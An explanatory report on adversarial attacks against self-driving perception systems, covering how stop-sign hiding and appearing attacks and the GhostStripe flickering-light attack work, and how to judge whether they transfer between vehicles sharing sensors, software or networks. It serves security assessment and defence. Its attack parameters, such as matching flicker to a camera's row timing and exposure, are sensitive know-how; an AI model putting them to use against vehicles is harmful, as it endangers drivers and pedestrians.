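# Whether an attack on one self-driving system's perception works on others that share its parts

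## How driving systems see, and two ways a weakness can spread

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle, either alone or under a driver's supervision. The engineering society SAE grades these systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which carmakers already sell widely, the system controls steering and speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 4, it needs no driver, but only under set conditions, such as within a mapped district. Every level above Level 0 depends on perception, the step that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, which shapes are vehicles and what the signs require.

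Perception today relies on neural networks. An adversarial attack is an input, such as a printed pattern or a light signal, designed to make a perception system give a wrong output. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems and found that more than 86% of the work focused on perception. Most of those papers studied one system at a time. Yet driving systems from different makers often contain the same sensors, software or pretrained networks, so an attack on one may also work on others. An attack transfers when it is designed on one system, the source, and succeeds against another, the target, without redesign.

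### From the lens to the brake

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign passes through the lens of the car's forward camera and lands on the image sensor, the chip that converts light into numbers. *SoK* (2024), a separate survey of vehicle camera security, distinguishes the sensor from the camera, which adds optics and electronics around the chip. An assessor may therefore find the same sensor in cameras with different brand names. Automotive sensors often have a high dynamic range, which lets them capture both a sign in deep shade and a bright sky in one frame.

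The sensor sends its readings as a serial stream to a computer, which unpacks the stream and passes it to the image signal processor (ISP). The ISP is the hardware and software that turn raw readings into the image a model receives. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists the usual steps. Demosaicing comes first. Each point on a typical colour sensor records only one colour, so the ISP estimates the other two from neighbouring points. White balance and colour correction then compensate for the tint of the light and the quirks of the sensor. Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of an ordinary image. The last steps are denoising, sharpening and gamma correction, which adjusts the brightness curve. Engineers developed this chain to make images look good to people, and errors from an early step can build up through the later ones. Any pattern on the sign also passes through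 the ISP before it reaches the network, so two cars with identical networks but different ISPs give those networks different pixels.

The next stage is the detector, a neural network that finds and labels objects. Its first and largest part, the backbone, turns pixels into features such as edges, textures and shapes. Later layers turn those features into boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in one pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region. Both types might output a box labeled "stop sign" with 94% confidence for this frame.

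A driving system rarely acts on a single frame. A tracker links detections across frames into a track, a running record that one object exists at one place. It keeps the track for a while after detections stop, so that the system does not lose the sign when a passing lorry blocks it. Localization determines where the car is, and prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner combines all of this to plan a stop at the line, then sends a path and speed to the controller, which applies the brake.

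### Three open stacks, and a design without the stages

Carmakers keep most of their driving software closed, so outsiders learn a good deal from open driving stacks, which are publicly available software for running a driving system. Three of these stacks come up repeatedly in the research.

The American company comma develops openpilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, with outside contributors. Private owners run it by installing comma's device in an ordinary car, and comma's list, *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*, names the compatible models.

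Baidu, the Chinese technology company, publishes Apollo, a stack for cars that carry lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras. Researchers and developers run it on instrumented test cars, and ApolloAuto's *Releases* lists two production models, the GAC GE3 and the GWM WEY VV6, among Apollo's certified vehicles.

According to the World Economic Forum's *TIER IV* profile, Shinpei Kato first developed Autoware at Nagoya University, the Autoware Foundation now supports it, and the Japanese company TIER IV leads its development. Universities and companies run it on a range of vehicles. *Driving On* (Meka, Gutha and colleagues, 2026) describes the University at Buffalo's 2017 Lincoln MKZ, and ASAM's *Product Directory* lists robotaxis, shuttles and industrial platforms.

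The published counts don't clearly show how far a flaw in one of these stacks would reach. The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Overview* lists 30 types of vehicle, 20 countries and 500 companies, but gives no date or number of vehicles on the road. Meka's group, which runs the software itself, still calls real-world deployments of open stacks small. That may change, because in September 2026 the Autoware Foundation announced a partnership with the chipmaker Renesas to bring driving systems to carmakers.

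Apollo and Autoware follow the chain of separate stages, but openpilot mostly does not. Its driving network is end-to-end, meaning it goes from camera frames to a driving action without hand-written rules about lanes or signs. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such designs served only for demonstration, but comma dates its first shipped end-to-end models to 2021. In the release described in *openpilot 0.11*, one network still predicts lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. These outputs feed the display rather than the driving policy, although a fallback uses the prediction of the car ahead. The policy is a small transformer (a network type that weighs parts of a sequence against each other) that works from two seconds of context.

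This changes what counts as evidence of a successful attack. In a system with separate stages, a stop sign missing from the detector's output is a fault at a known place, and an engineer can trace its effects through the later stages. In openpilot, the lane lines on the screen do not establish whether an attack has affected the steering, whether they bend or look normal.

### What an attack on the stop sign can achieve

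The two basic attacks on perception at the junction are a hiding attack, which makes the system miss the real stop sign, and an appearing attack, which makes it detect a stop sign where none stands. Both terms come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which tested both attacks on stop signs, cars and people, among other objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls them "disappearance" and "creation" attacks.

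How an attacker finds a working pattern depends on what they know about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system's internals, including the network's weights. The attacker can then calculate how a small change in each part of a sticker would raise or lower the detector's confidence, make the change that helps most, and repeat. If the pattern must work outdoors, the calculation must also account for changes in distance, angle and light, which *NaturalAE* (2020) simulates by transforming the image at each round. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of the internals. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may lack the weights but be able to read the confidence scores. About two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box, although an outsider attacking a carmaker's closed system would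 face the black-box case.

Attackers who cannot inspect the target system usually work on a surrogate model instead, a network they can inspect. They design the sticker white-box against the surrogate and then try it on the target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes the use of such adversarial inputs as "evasion attacks" and includes a separate heading for transferability in its terminology.

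The last distinction is between two meanings of "works", and confusing them is the most common way to misread published success rates. An attack succeeds at the model level when the network gives a wrong output, such as missing a stop sign in one frame. It succeeds at the system level when the whole vehicle system displays or does the wrong thing, such as failing to stop. Shen's group measured the gap in simulation by reproducing three published hiding attacks and driving a simulated car towards the doctored sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. All three attacks did very well at the model level. The best hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within ten metres, and in close to 100% over its best run of 50 consecutive frames. But two of the attacks never made the car run the sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

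The tracker explains most of this. The detector had found the sign from farther away, before the attack began to work, and the tracker was still keeping the sign's track when the detections stopped. The track expired only at the lowest speed, when the car spent enough frames close to the sign. The result comes from a simulator and one tracker with commonly recommended settings, so it does not predict what a given production car will do. But it does show that a frame-by-frame success rate is not the chance that a car runs a stop sign. Only 7.4% of the attack papers on camera object detection in the survey included any system-level test.

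Production cars may keep a sign in memory for even longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops it within three seconds. With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could register the sign, because one detection is enough to store it, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

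In a simplified calculation, the system has *n* separate chances to register the sign, and the attack succeeds at each independently with probability *p*. Hiding then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, hiding works about 35% of the time and appearing practically always. Real chances are not independent, because neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true numbers will differ, but Wang and colleagues prove that under such a memory hiding is never easier than appearing. When they rescored earlier attacks, some reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box knowledge.

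### The same flaw twice, or two models that fail alike

Suppose a sticker hides the stop sign from car A, at whichever level, and someone asks whether it would also work on car B. "Transfer" covers two situations here that require different evidence.

One way is through a common flaw, where car B contains the same flawed part as car A. If both cars run the same detector with the same weights, the weakness that the sticker exploits in A is also in B. Both manufacturers installed the same flaw, so it did not spread from one model to another. The flawed part could also be an image sensor that reacts badly to a certain light, or tracking code that drops objects too early.

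In the other case, car B runs a different detector, which other people designed and trained, but the sticker still fools it. This is transfer between different models. It happens often enough to make surrogate models useful to attackers, because of what separately trained networks learn in common.

An inventory of parts can show whether two vehicles share a flaw. If A and B have identical weight files, an engineer knows without an experiment that B has the weakness too. The inventory has to be exact, because Apollo's version 9.0 replaced the default camera detector, and two vehicles that both "run Apollo" may therefore use different detectors. Even if B has the flaw, the attack may not affect B the same way. B's ISP may alter the pattern before it reaches the network, and B's tracker may keep track of the sign during the frames in which the detector misses it.

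A list of shared parts can't show whether an attack will transfer between different models, so someone has to test it on the target. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues had a doctored stop sign that fooled a classifier standing in for a detector. The classifier received an image already cropped to the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tried those signs on two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and they fooled neither. The paper argued that a detector is probably much harder to attack because it has to find its own box around the sign and does so imprecisely. Within a year, researchers had built posters and stickers that did fool detectors. More recently, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) took an appearing attack designed white-box, disguised as ordinary logos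 or street art, and reported that it transferred to the sign-recognition systems of two commercial vehicles. A list of parts would not have predicted either the failure in 2017 or the success in 2025. A negative test result also covers only the attack that was tried, and a better one may follow.

Confusing the two situations leads to mistakes in both directions. An assessor who relies on road trials to detect a shared flaw may see the car stop each time and clear a vehicle that demonstrably contains the defect. An assessor who judges transfer by comparing parts may clear a vehicle because it shares nothing with the first, or condemn it because both "use a camera and a neural network", though neither fact establishes whether the attack will transfer.

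Some cases fall between the two. A manufacturer may take a published backbone and train it further on its own images, so the two versions share an origin but have different weights. Two networks may also differ in structure but have learned from the same images. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN were both trained on the public COCO photo collection. In such cases, the inventory gives reason to suspect that the target is vulnerable, but only measurement can confirm it.

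### The assessor's questions

Someone who knows of an attack on one system needs to answer six questions to judge whether it also works on another. The order matters because an early answer can make a later, more expensive step unnecessary.

1. Which parts do the two systems share, down to version and configuration?
2. Which part does the attack depend on: the sensor, the ISP, the network, or the code that follows it? A shared sensor says little about an attack that exploits the detector's weights.
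3. If the attack depends on a network and the two networks differ, what have experiments measured about its success across models, and how closely do those models resemble the target's?
4. Does the attack change what the whole vehicle displays or does, at realistic speeds and distances?
5. If an open project maintains the affected part, how does that project review its security, and would its review have caught this flaw?
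6. Who needs to know about the flaw, and how will a fix reach every system that contains the part?

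## Finding out which parts two systems share

An assessor lists the parts of each system layer by layer, from the camera to the data used to train the networks, and compares the two lists. Each entry should give the exact part number or file, its version and settings, and the evidence for it, with a date. Anything the evidence doesn't establish should be marked "unknown", because someone may later take a blank to mean "different" and clear a vehicle that has the flaw.

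| Layer | What proves a match | Where to look | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sensor and lens | Sensor part number and revision, lens model | Hardware lists, data sheets, teardowns | A hardware list describes the design, and a teardown describes one unit |
| ISP | ISP chip or software, firmware, tuning | Data sheets, manuals, the supplier | Makers seldom publish the tuning |
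| Supplier vision module | Chip generation and software release | Company filings, announcements, teardowns | Filings give totals, not the release in a given car |
| Computer and reference design | The board, and which parts of the design the maker kept | Announcements, installation guides, teardowns | Announcements often describe plans |
| Driving software | Exact release or commit, plus the start-up settings | Repositories, software bills of materials | Private changes don't appear in public code |
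| Pretrained backbone | The weights themselves | Model cards, download scripts, weight files | Names and file formats change when projects copy a network |
| Training data | Datasets and their versions | Model cards, papers, training code | Developers often leave it undocumented |

Evidence from the vehicle itself is more reliable than any document. An engineer with access can read the markings on the chips and compute each installed file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. For someone without access, the best evidence is usually documentation the maker wrote for installers. A research paper that mentions a product in passing is much weaker evidence.

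### The camera in Apollo's reference design

The main makers of automotive image sensors are onsemi, OmniVision and Sony. Each sells many different sensors, so if two systems share a sensor maker, their part numbers are still needed to tell whether they share a sensor. The camera's brand is even less informative, because a company such as Leopard Imaging, an American camera maker, builds cameras around sensors from all three. *LI-USB30-AR0820-GMSL3 User Guide* (Hache, 2025) covers the setup of a Leopard camera with an onsemi sensor, *LI-USB30-OX08D10-GM2B User Guide* (Hache, 2025) covers one with an OmniVision sensor, and Leopard Imaging's *LI-USB30-IMX477 Setup Guide* covers one with a Sony sensor. Two systems whose inventories both list a "Leopard camera" may therefore have no image sensor in common.

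Baidu publishes installation guides for teams that convert an ordinary car into a test vehicle using Apollo's hardware reference design. The guide for Apollo 2.0 names the computer, the radar and the camera, Leopard's LI-USB30-AR023ZWDR, and offers a choice of lidars. Apollo's *Guide for LI-USB30-AZ023WDRB* adds that the camera's sensor and its image signal processor, the AP0202, both come from ON Semiconductor (now onsemi).

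The title and text of that Apollo page give different part numbers for the same camera, and the text calls the sensor "AZ023Z". Leopard Imaging's *LI-USB30-AR023ZWDR Data Sheet* matches the part number in the text and confirms that the camera has a built-in AP0202. An assessor who searched supplier records for the number in the title could find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody else uses the camera. It is safer to search for every spelling and then identify the camera from the manufacturer's data sheet.

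The next step is to find out whether a particular Apollo car has this camera. Apollo supports cameras from Leopard, Truly and Wissen, but the Truly and Wissen cameras work only in cars with Apollo's sensor unit, an extra box that connects sensors to the computer. Knowing that a car runs Apollo is therefore not enough to identify its camera, but if the car lacks the sensor unit, the camera is probably a Leopard.

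Two systems that use the same camera model can still differ in lens and firmware. Apollo recommends two cameras with a short lens and one with a long lens for recognising traffic lights, so cameras with the same part number can produce different-sized images of the same object. The camera also needs a firmware change before an external signal can trigger its exposures, so two units with identical labels may run different firmware. An inventory should record the lens and firmware separately.

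Leopard Imaging lists machine vision, medical cameras, video conferencing and scientific cameras as the camera's applications, but not driving. The other documented user is the research group of Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), which tested a light-based attack on the camera in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* and noted that Apollo's reference design includes it. The evidence thus connects the camera to Apollo test cars, laboratories and equipment outside driving, but not to any named production car.

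The sensor could be used in more systems than the camera. Another brand's camera with the same sensor but a different ISP would share a weakness in how the sensor captures light, but not one in the AP0202 ISP. An assessor has to search for such cameras by the sensor's part number, since neither Apollo's hardware list nor the Leopard brand name would identify them.

Guo and colleagues also mention Tesla, but only to note that both Tesla and Apollo use CMOS cameras. CMOS is the standard technology for image sensors, used in phones, webcams and nearly all car cameras. Many CMOS sensors expose an image row by row, which the attack exploits, but others expose all rows at once. The attacker also needs to know the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, and two CMOS cameras can differ in all four. Knowing that both systems use CMOS sensors is therefore almost no help in predicting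 whether the attack would work on a Tesla.

### One chip across fifty carmakers

The most visible part that production cars share is the vision module bought from a supplier. The Israeli company Mobileye sells EyeQ, a family of chips that run the company's own vision software. In the basic product, the chip sits at the windscreen and handles functions such as collision warnings, lane departure warnings and speed limit display.

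Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the company's products had gone into more than 230 million vehicles, across about 1,400 models, by the end of 2025. The company was working with more than 50 carmakers. It shipped about 35.7 million systems in 2025, up from 29.0 million the year before.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, reported that EyeQ shipments rose 11% in the first nine months of 2026, while he estimated that world car production fell 1% (Globes, *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3*, 2026). The company forecasts slightly more than 39 million chips for the whole year (MarketBeat, *Mobileye Global Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, 2026).

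The totals are good evidence because a company risks legal penalties for false statements in such a filing. However, the 230 million is a running total, which may include cars that have since left the road, and the 1,400 models include country and year variants counted separately. Chips outnumber cars because SuperVision, Mobileye's hands-off product, uses two EyeQ chips per vehicle.

The filing also describes software that these cars share. From the fifth EyeQ generation onwards, carmakers can customise how the car drives through a software platform called DXP, but Mobileye supplies the perception software and the core driving policy and keeps both the same. Two brands whose cars feel quite different to drive may therefore recognise signs and vehicles with the same software, and an attack on that software could affect both.

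But cars with an EyeQ chip can differ in chip generation, software and cameras, so they shouldn't all be treated as the same target. Several generations of the chip are on the road, and cars with the same generation may run different software releases. SuperVision receives updates over the air, so two cars of the same model can run different versions until both have installed the latest one. SuperVision uses 11 cameras, while a newer product, Surround ADAS, uses up to six. Third parties supply the cameras for both products, so the same perception software may receive images from different sensors and lenses.

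An inventory that lists only product names can also miss shared parts. Surround ADAS uses SuperVision's software stack. Chauffeur, a planned product that will let drivers take their eyes off the road, shares its main computer board with SuperVision.

A teardown would also miss a shared map. More than 8 million cars send short descriptions of the road to Mobileye, which combines them into a common map and sends it back to vehicles. An assessor should record whether a car uses this map, because a car that does has a source of information about the road besides its own cameras.

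Announcements show where sharing is likely to grow, but they belong in a separate column for planned vehicles because their figures don't include cars already on the road. In January 2026 Mobileye reported repeat orders for basic driver assistance from all ten of its largest customers. It also announced that a large US carmaker would use the EyeQ6 High chip and Mobileye's software across a wide range of models. The company expects 19 million units in total from its first two Surround ADAS customers. In July, Mobileye (2026) added a high-volume programme with Stellantis.

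Carmakers can also share a whole reference design. NVIDIA's DRIVE Hyperion combines the company's computer with a specified set of cameras, radars and other sensors. In October 2025 NVIDIA named Stellantis, Lucid and Mercedes-Benz among the carmakers working with Hyperion 10. That is a reason to ask those companies about common parts, but their cars will not necessarily have the same cameras or software, because a carmaker can adapt the design or put its own driving software on the same computer.

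In January 2026 NVIDIA also introduced Alpamayo, a family of open driving models, and named Lucid, JLR and Uber among the interested companies. NVIDIA presents these mainly as teacher models for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller network to imitate the large one and installs only the smaller network in the car. A comparison of weight files would then find no match between the car's network and Alpamayo, even though one learned from the other. Only the developer's training records would show the connection.

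### Driving software and its settings

openpilot is the clearest case of open software shared across brands. It keeps the code for each car's controls apart from the common code for perception and planning. Two cars from different makers on comma's list of more than 325 supported models therefore run the same driving network if they have the same openpilot release. For an attack on that network, the badge on the car hardly matters. It may still matter for the result, because the code that limits steering and braking varies by brand.

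Published deployments of Apollo and Autoware are few or loosely counted, and each stack offers so many options that its name and version do not identify what a vehicle runs. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which describes version 2.0.0, lists six start-up files for different combinations of lidar, radar and camera. A separate setting selects the main lidar detector from six options. The default is CenterPoint, a widely used network that finds objects in lidar data.

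The assessor therefore needs the settings from the vehicle, not just the version number. Labels in the code can also be misleading. In the camera-only set-up of Autoware 2.0.0, a detector called BEVDet sends its results through a channel named after StreamPETR, a different detector, so someone who read only the channel name would record the wrong network. Score thresholds also differ. The default settings keep BEVDet detections that score at least 0.2 and CenterPoint detections that score at least 0.35. If two systems use the same weights but different thresholds, one may report an object that the other ignores.

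A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. If the maker generated it from the installed software, it is strong evidence of which libraries and versions two vehicles share. It is weaker evidence of shared perception parts, because it may leave out the trained networks and the start-up settings. Two vehicles with matching SBOMs may therefore use the same code to run different networks.

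Source repositories have a similar gap because the networks are large files that projects often keep elsewhere. Apollo 1000 Questions' *How to Download Apollo Perception Models?* (2024) explains that Apollo removed the networks from its source code in version 8.0 and now manages them with a separate tool. Autoware's *Machine learning models* describes a setup script that downloads them automatically. Two default installations made with the same version of this script should have the same networks, unless someone replaced a file afterwards. An assessor should save the download script along with the code, because its links identify the exact files.

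### A network copied from Apollo to Autoware

Autoware offers a lidar network taken from Apollo. The network groups the lidar's point cloud, a set of measured points in space, into obstacles such as cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians. According to the notes for Autoware's package *lidar_apollo_instance_segmentation*, which link to the network's trained files in Apollo's repository, Apollo provided those files. The package downloads them automatically during installation and includes no training code.

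This is unusually good evidence, because the project that copied the network documented where it came from. The links point to fixed versions of Apollo's repository, so an assessor can retrieve the original files. Apollo's network has three sets of weights, for Velodyne lidars with 16, 64 and 128 beams, so two vehicles that both use "the Apollo network" may have different weights if their lidars differ.

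Autoware was already using a network copied from Apollo in April 2019. A user's log from that month, in the forum post *when I click lidar_cnn_baidu_detect, i got this*, shows an Autoware node starting with Apollo's network file for the 64-beam lidar. In a later discussion, yukihiro, an engineer at TIER IV, said that in the team's experience this network was more accurate than PointPillars, another lidar detector. Autoware 2.0.0 still offers "apollo" as one of its six lidar detector options, but the default is CenterPoint, so a standard installation doesn't run the Apollo network.

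The name "apollo" in a vehicle's settings also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle uses Apollo's original weights. It might instead use a fine-tuned version, which has been trained further on new data, or a network with the same structure that someone trained from scratch. yukihiro wrote that TIER IV was working on fine-tuning the network. In *Unified ML Inference in Autoware*, a member of TIER IV's perception team presented a version trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The code repository *Train lidar_apollo_instance_segmentation CNN with Nuscenes* lets others do the same. A second package, Autoware's *lidar_apollo_segmentation_tvm*, also follows Apollo's design and lets users supply a network they compiled themselves.

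Hashes alone can't tell these cases apart. Apollo published its files in Caffe format, while an older copy of Autoware's *Machine learning models* lists three files for the same lidar types in ONNX format. Conversion changes the file, so the hashes would differ even if every weight were the same. The engineer has to open both files and compare the weights layer by layer, allowing for small rounding differences.

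Networks are even harder to compare once they are on the vehicle. Autoware often converts a network again into a TensorRT engine, which runs quickly on one type of NVIDIA processor. Autoware Foundation's *BEVDet for Autoware* explains, for a camera network, that an engine works only with the processor type and software version used to build it. Two cars with different processors would therefore have different engine files even if both came from the same ONNX network. It is better to compare the ONNX files if they are still on the vehicles.

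If the weights do match, an attack that works on the network in Apollo is well worth testing on the Autoware vehicle, but the rest of the two systems may still differ. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes a filter that uses a map to discard points outside roads and junctions before they reach the network. If the Autoware vehicle doesn't apply the same filter, its copy of the network receives different input. The vehicle may also use a different score threshold.

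### Backbones, fine-tuned versions and training data

A shared backbone is harder to trace than a whole network copied from one stack to another, because a finished detector's name may not mention the public backbone its developers started from. The configuration name of Autoware's BEVDet includes "r50", which conventionally stands for ResNet-50, a widely used image backbone. That establishes the structure, but an assessor needs the training code or the developers' confirmation to show that two ResNet-50 backbones also started from the same weights.

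Names of network families cover even more variety, so knowing that two systems both run YOLO reveals only slightly more about which parts they share than knowing that both use CMOS sensors. *AWML* (2025), which describes a framework for training and deploying Autoware's perception models, notes that industry has widely adopted the YOLO detectors. It also lists MobileNet and EfficientNet among the common choices where computing power is limited. The older list of Autoware models contains seven weight files from YOLO versions 3 to 5 alone, several for the related YOLOX, and traffic light classifiers built on either MobileNetV2 or EfficientNet.

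Fine-tuning produces closely related networks within a single project. *Architecture for ML model*, a design document for Autoware's models, describes a base model that developers tune in stages for particular vehicles and places. Its examples are a Japanese taxi and a minibus. Other projects use the base model directly, so two of them could have identical weights. The entry for the taxi and the minibus should read "same origin, fine-tuned separately".

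Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a network, are the best public source on training data, but their quality varies. The card for BEVDet is a good one. According to the Autoware Foundation, the network was trained only on nuScenes, generalises poorly to other data and needs retraining before anyone uses it on their own vehicle and cameras. A serious deployment is therefore likely to use different weights, even if its settings still name BEVDet. The card also links to the training code, but the original download had no version number, so older installations may be hard to match to a particular file.

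The Autoware Foundation's model card, *StreamPETR for Autoware*, names the published design and the training project but states that the datasets used to train these weights are not publicly documented, so the training-data entry has to be "unknown". The card also shows that Autoware resizes, crops and adjusts the images in code outside the network file. Two vehicles with identical StreamPETR weights could therefore give them differently prepared images.

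Training data, where it is known, can connect networks that have no weights or structure in common. BEVDet was trained on camera images from nuScenes, and the retrained version of Apollo's lidar network was trained on lidar data from the same dataset. According to *Autoware.Universe Deep Dive*, a set of third-party notes, the standard CenterPoint model was also trained on about 28,000 frames from nuScenes, along with 11,000 of TIER IV's own. Shared training code is a weaker connection. Autoware's *Training and deploying models* credits the public open-mmlab repositories, which any developer can use with different data.

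## Judging whether a camera attack works on another vehicle

Some attacks exploit the way a camera turns light into an image, so the image is already wrong when it reaches the neural network. Each depends on a particular property of the camera, such as the order in which it exposes its rows or the lack of an infrared filter. An assessor who knows the property can sometimes tell from the data sheet for a second vehicle's camera that the attack won't work on that vehicle, without a road test.

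Even if the second camera has the property the attack exploits, the attack may fail because the attacker tuned the light to the first camera's timing and lens, or because the second vehicle's network reads the altered image correctly. It therefore matters which cameras the researchers tested, and whether they measured a changed image, a wrong reading by the network or a wrong action by the vehicle.

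### How row-by-row exposure turns flicker into stripes

A rolling shutter exposes an image row by row, while a global shutter exposes all rows at once. With a rolling shutter, light that changes quickly, including ordinary mains lighting, affects some rows more than others. *BurstDeflicker* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dark bands that mains lighting leaves in short exposures and notes that they can also disturb object detection and tracking.

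Guo and colleagues set out the mathematics. Suppose each row starts its exposure a time *r* after the row above it and collects light for a time *T*. Row *v* then collects light from time *vr* to time *vr* + *T*. If a lamp's brightness at time *t* is *f*(*t*), on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel in that row has the value

*A* + *B* × *g*(*v*), where *g*(*v*) = (1/*T*) ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, taken from *vr* to *vr* + *T*.

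Here *A* is the pixel's value without the lamp, and *B* is what the lamp would add if it stayed fully on. Both vary with the scene, but *g*, the lamp's average brightness during the exposure, depends only on the row, so the flicker appears as horizontal stripes. A lamp that varies its red, green and blue light separately produces coloured stripes.

A rolling shutter is a weakness mainly when exposures are short, because a long exposure averages out most of the flicker. If a lamp flickers smoothly *F* times a second and each row is exposed for *T* seconds, the stripes keep a fraction |sin(π*FT*)/(π*FT*)| of the flicker's contrast. Lamps on 50 Hz mains flicker 100 times a second, so an exposure of 1/1000 of a second keeps about 98% of the contrast. An exposure of 1/100 of a second covers exactly one cycle, so every row receives the same amount of light and the stripes vanish.

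Early attacks showed that light could disrupt camera-based perception, but they did not achieve a steady effect on a moving car. In 2021 Sayles and colleagues used flickering light to make a network misclassify single images, and Köhler and colleagues aimed a laser into the lens, creating patterns that hid up to 75% of objects. In 2022 Yan and colleagues used a laser to make a system read a red traffic light as green and vice versa. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) points out that the traffic-light attack required the attacker to synchronise with the camera and track the car.

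### GhostStripe on the camera from Apollo's reference design

GhostStripe shines coloured light from a nearby LED onto the sign rather than into the camera lens. The colours flicker too fast for people to notice, so a driver sees a slightly brighter stop sign, but a rolling-shutter camera records coloured stripes across it. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the attack and adds a defence.

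A car is more likely to act on a wrong reading if the network repeats the same error over many frames. This is hard for the attacker to achieve because the stripes roll up or down the image unless the flicker is synchronized with the camera's frame rate. The sign also moves and grows in the image as the car approaches, so different stripes fall on it.

GhostStripe1, the simpler version of the attack, matches the camera's frame rate to keep the stripes still and tracks the car to adjust them. It cannot detect when each frame begins, so the height of the stripes is unpredictable and the attacker cannot choose which wrong sign the network outputs. GhostStripe2 adds a sensor on the camera's power wire that detects the start of each frame. This lets the attacker choose which wrong sign the network outputs, but installing the sensor requires physical access to the victim's car.

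The researchers drove a car past a real stop sign in daylight at about 10 km/h. With GhostStripe2, the network classified the sign as "priority road", the class the attackers had chosen, in an average of 83.2% of frames in the white-box setting and 82.4% in the black-box setting. With GhostStripe1, it misclassified the sign in 81.5% and 73.4% of frames, respectively, but the most common wrong class appeared in only about half of all frames. The paper's headline figures, 94% for GhostStripe1 and 97% for GhostStripe2, come from the best single runs. The averages are a better guide to how well the attacks would work on a second vehicle with the same camera and classifier.

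The attack's success also varied with the sign. In a stationary test of GhostStripe1, the network misread the stop sign in 89.8% of frames in the white-box setting and 81.9% in the black-box setting. The rates for the yield sign were lower, at 54.8% and 0%, probably because its triangular shape is distinctive.

These are all model-level results. The group used the camera from Apollo's reference design but ran its own sign classifier instead of Apollo's software. It did not test whether a car would drive through the junction, because it knew of no public driving software that responds to signs seen on the road. The study shows that the camera on an Apollo test car records the stripes, but it does not show how the car would respond.

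### Would the stripes work on a different camera?

Guo and colleagues tested GhostStripe on the road against one vehicle camera, the Leopard model. The attack also worked in a one-tenth-scale laboratory test on the Arducam AR1820HS, a small camera with a different rolling-shutter sensor. But GhostStripe adapts its light signal to one camera's specifications, and the researchers write that it is usually ineffective against cameras with different specifications.

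Rolling-shutter cameras share the weakness, but a signal tuned to one camera usually won't work on another. An attacker who knows the second camera's specifications can tune a new signal to it, so the first signal's failure doesn't show that the vehicle is safe.

The 2025 paper states that Tesla uses rolling-shutter cameras, but the group tested none of them, so GhostStripe has not been shown to work on Teslas. Assessing whether it does would require knowing the camera's row timing, exposure times and lens, then testing the attack on the camera itself.

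These properties matter because they determine how clearly stripes can appear on the sign. The number of rows that a sign covers in the image is

(focal length × sign height ÷ distance) × (number of rows ÷ sensor height).

The Leopard camera in the road test had a 12 mm lens and 1,088 rows on a sensor 3.26 mm high, so a stop sign 75 cm tall covers about 150 rows when seen from 20 metres. Each row starts its exposure 30 microseconds after the one above. At an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the exposures of rows up to 33 apart overlap, so several distinct stripes can fit on the sign. At 1/250 of a second, the overlap extends over 133 rows, nearly the whole sign, and the stripes blur together.

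In the laboratory, GhostStripe2 worked better at shorter exposures. At 1/750 of a second or shorter, it worked well over a range of distances. At 1/500, it worked well only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250, it never produced the chosen class, although the network still misread the sign in many frames at close range. Guo and colleagues argue that moving cars usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 to avoid motion blur. That is reasonable in daylight, but cameras use longer exposures in the dark, so an assessor should find out which exposure times the vehicle uses at different times of day.

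A lens with a shorter focal length makes the sign smaller in the image, which weakened the attack on the Arducam camera. A car with a telephoto lens can therefore be at greater risk than one with the same sensor and a wide-angle lens. Strong ambient light also weakened the attack, especially on reflective signs seen from far away. Speed made no noticeable difference between 10 and 30 km/h.

### Preventing the stripes or removing them

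A global shutter would remove the weakness, because every row would receive the same light. A sensor that exposes its rows in random order would scatter the stripes. Both require new hardware, and Guo and colleagues discuss but do not test them. A second camera with different specifications may also help, but only if the software relies on it enough. Apollo, for example, uses its telephoto camera for traffic lights by default and keeps a wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera.

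GhostBuster, the group's defence, is software that runs between the sign detector and the classifier. It first looks for rows where the colour changes in the same direction all the way across the sign. On images from the road tests, this check detected 95.9% of the altered signs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones. The researchers also trained a neural network, which detected every altered sign in synthetic test images but only 73.8% of those in the road images, so they kept the simpler check.

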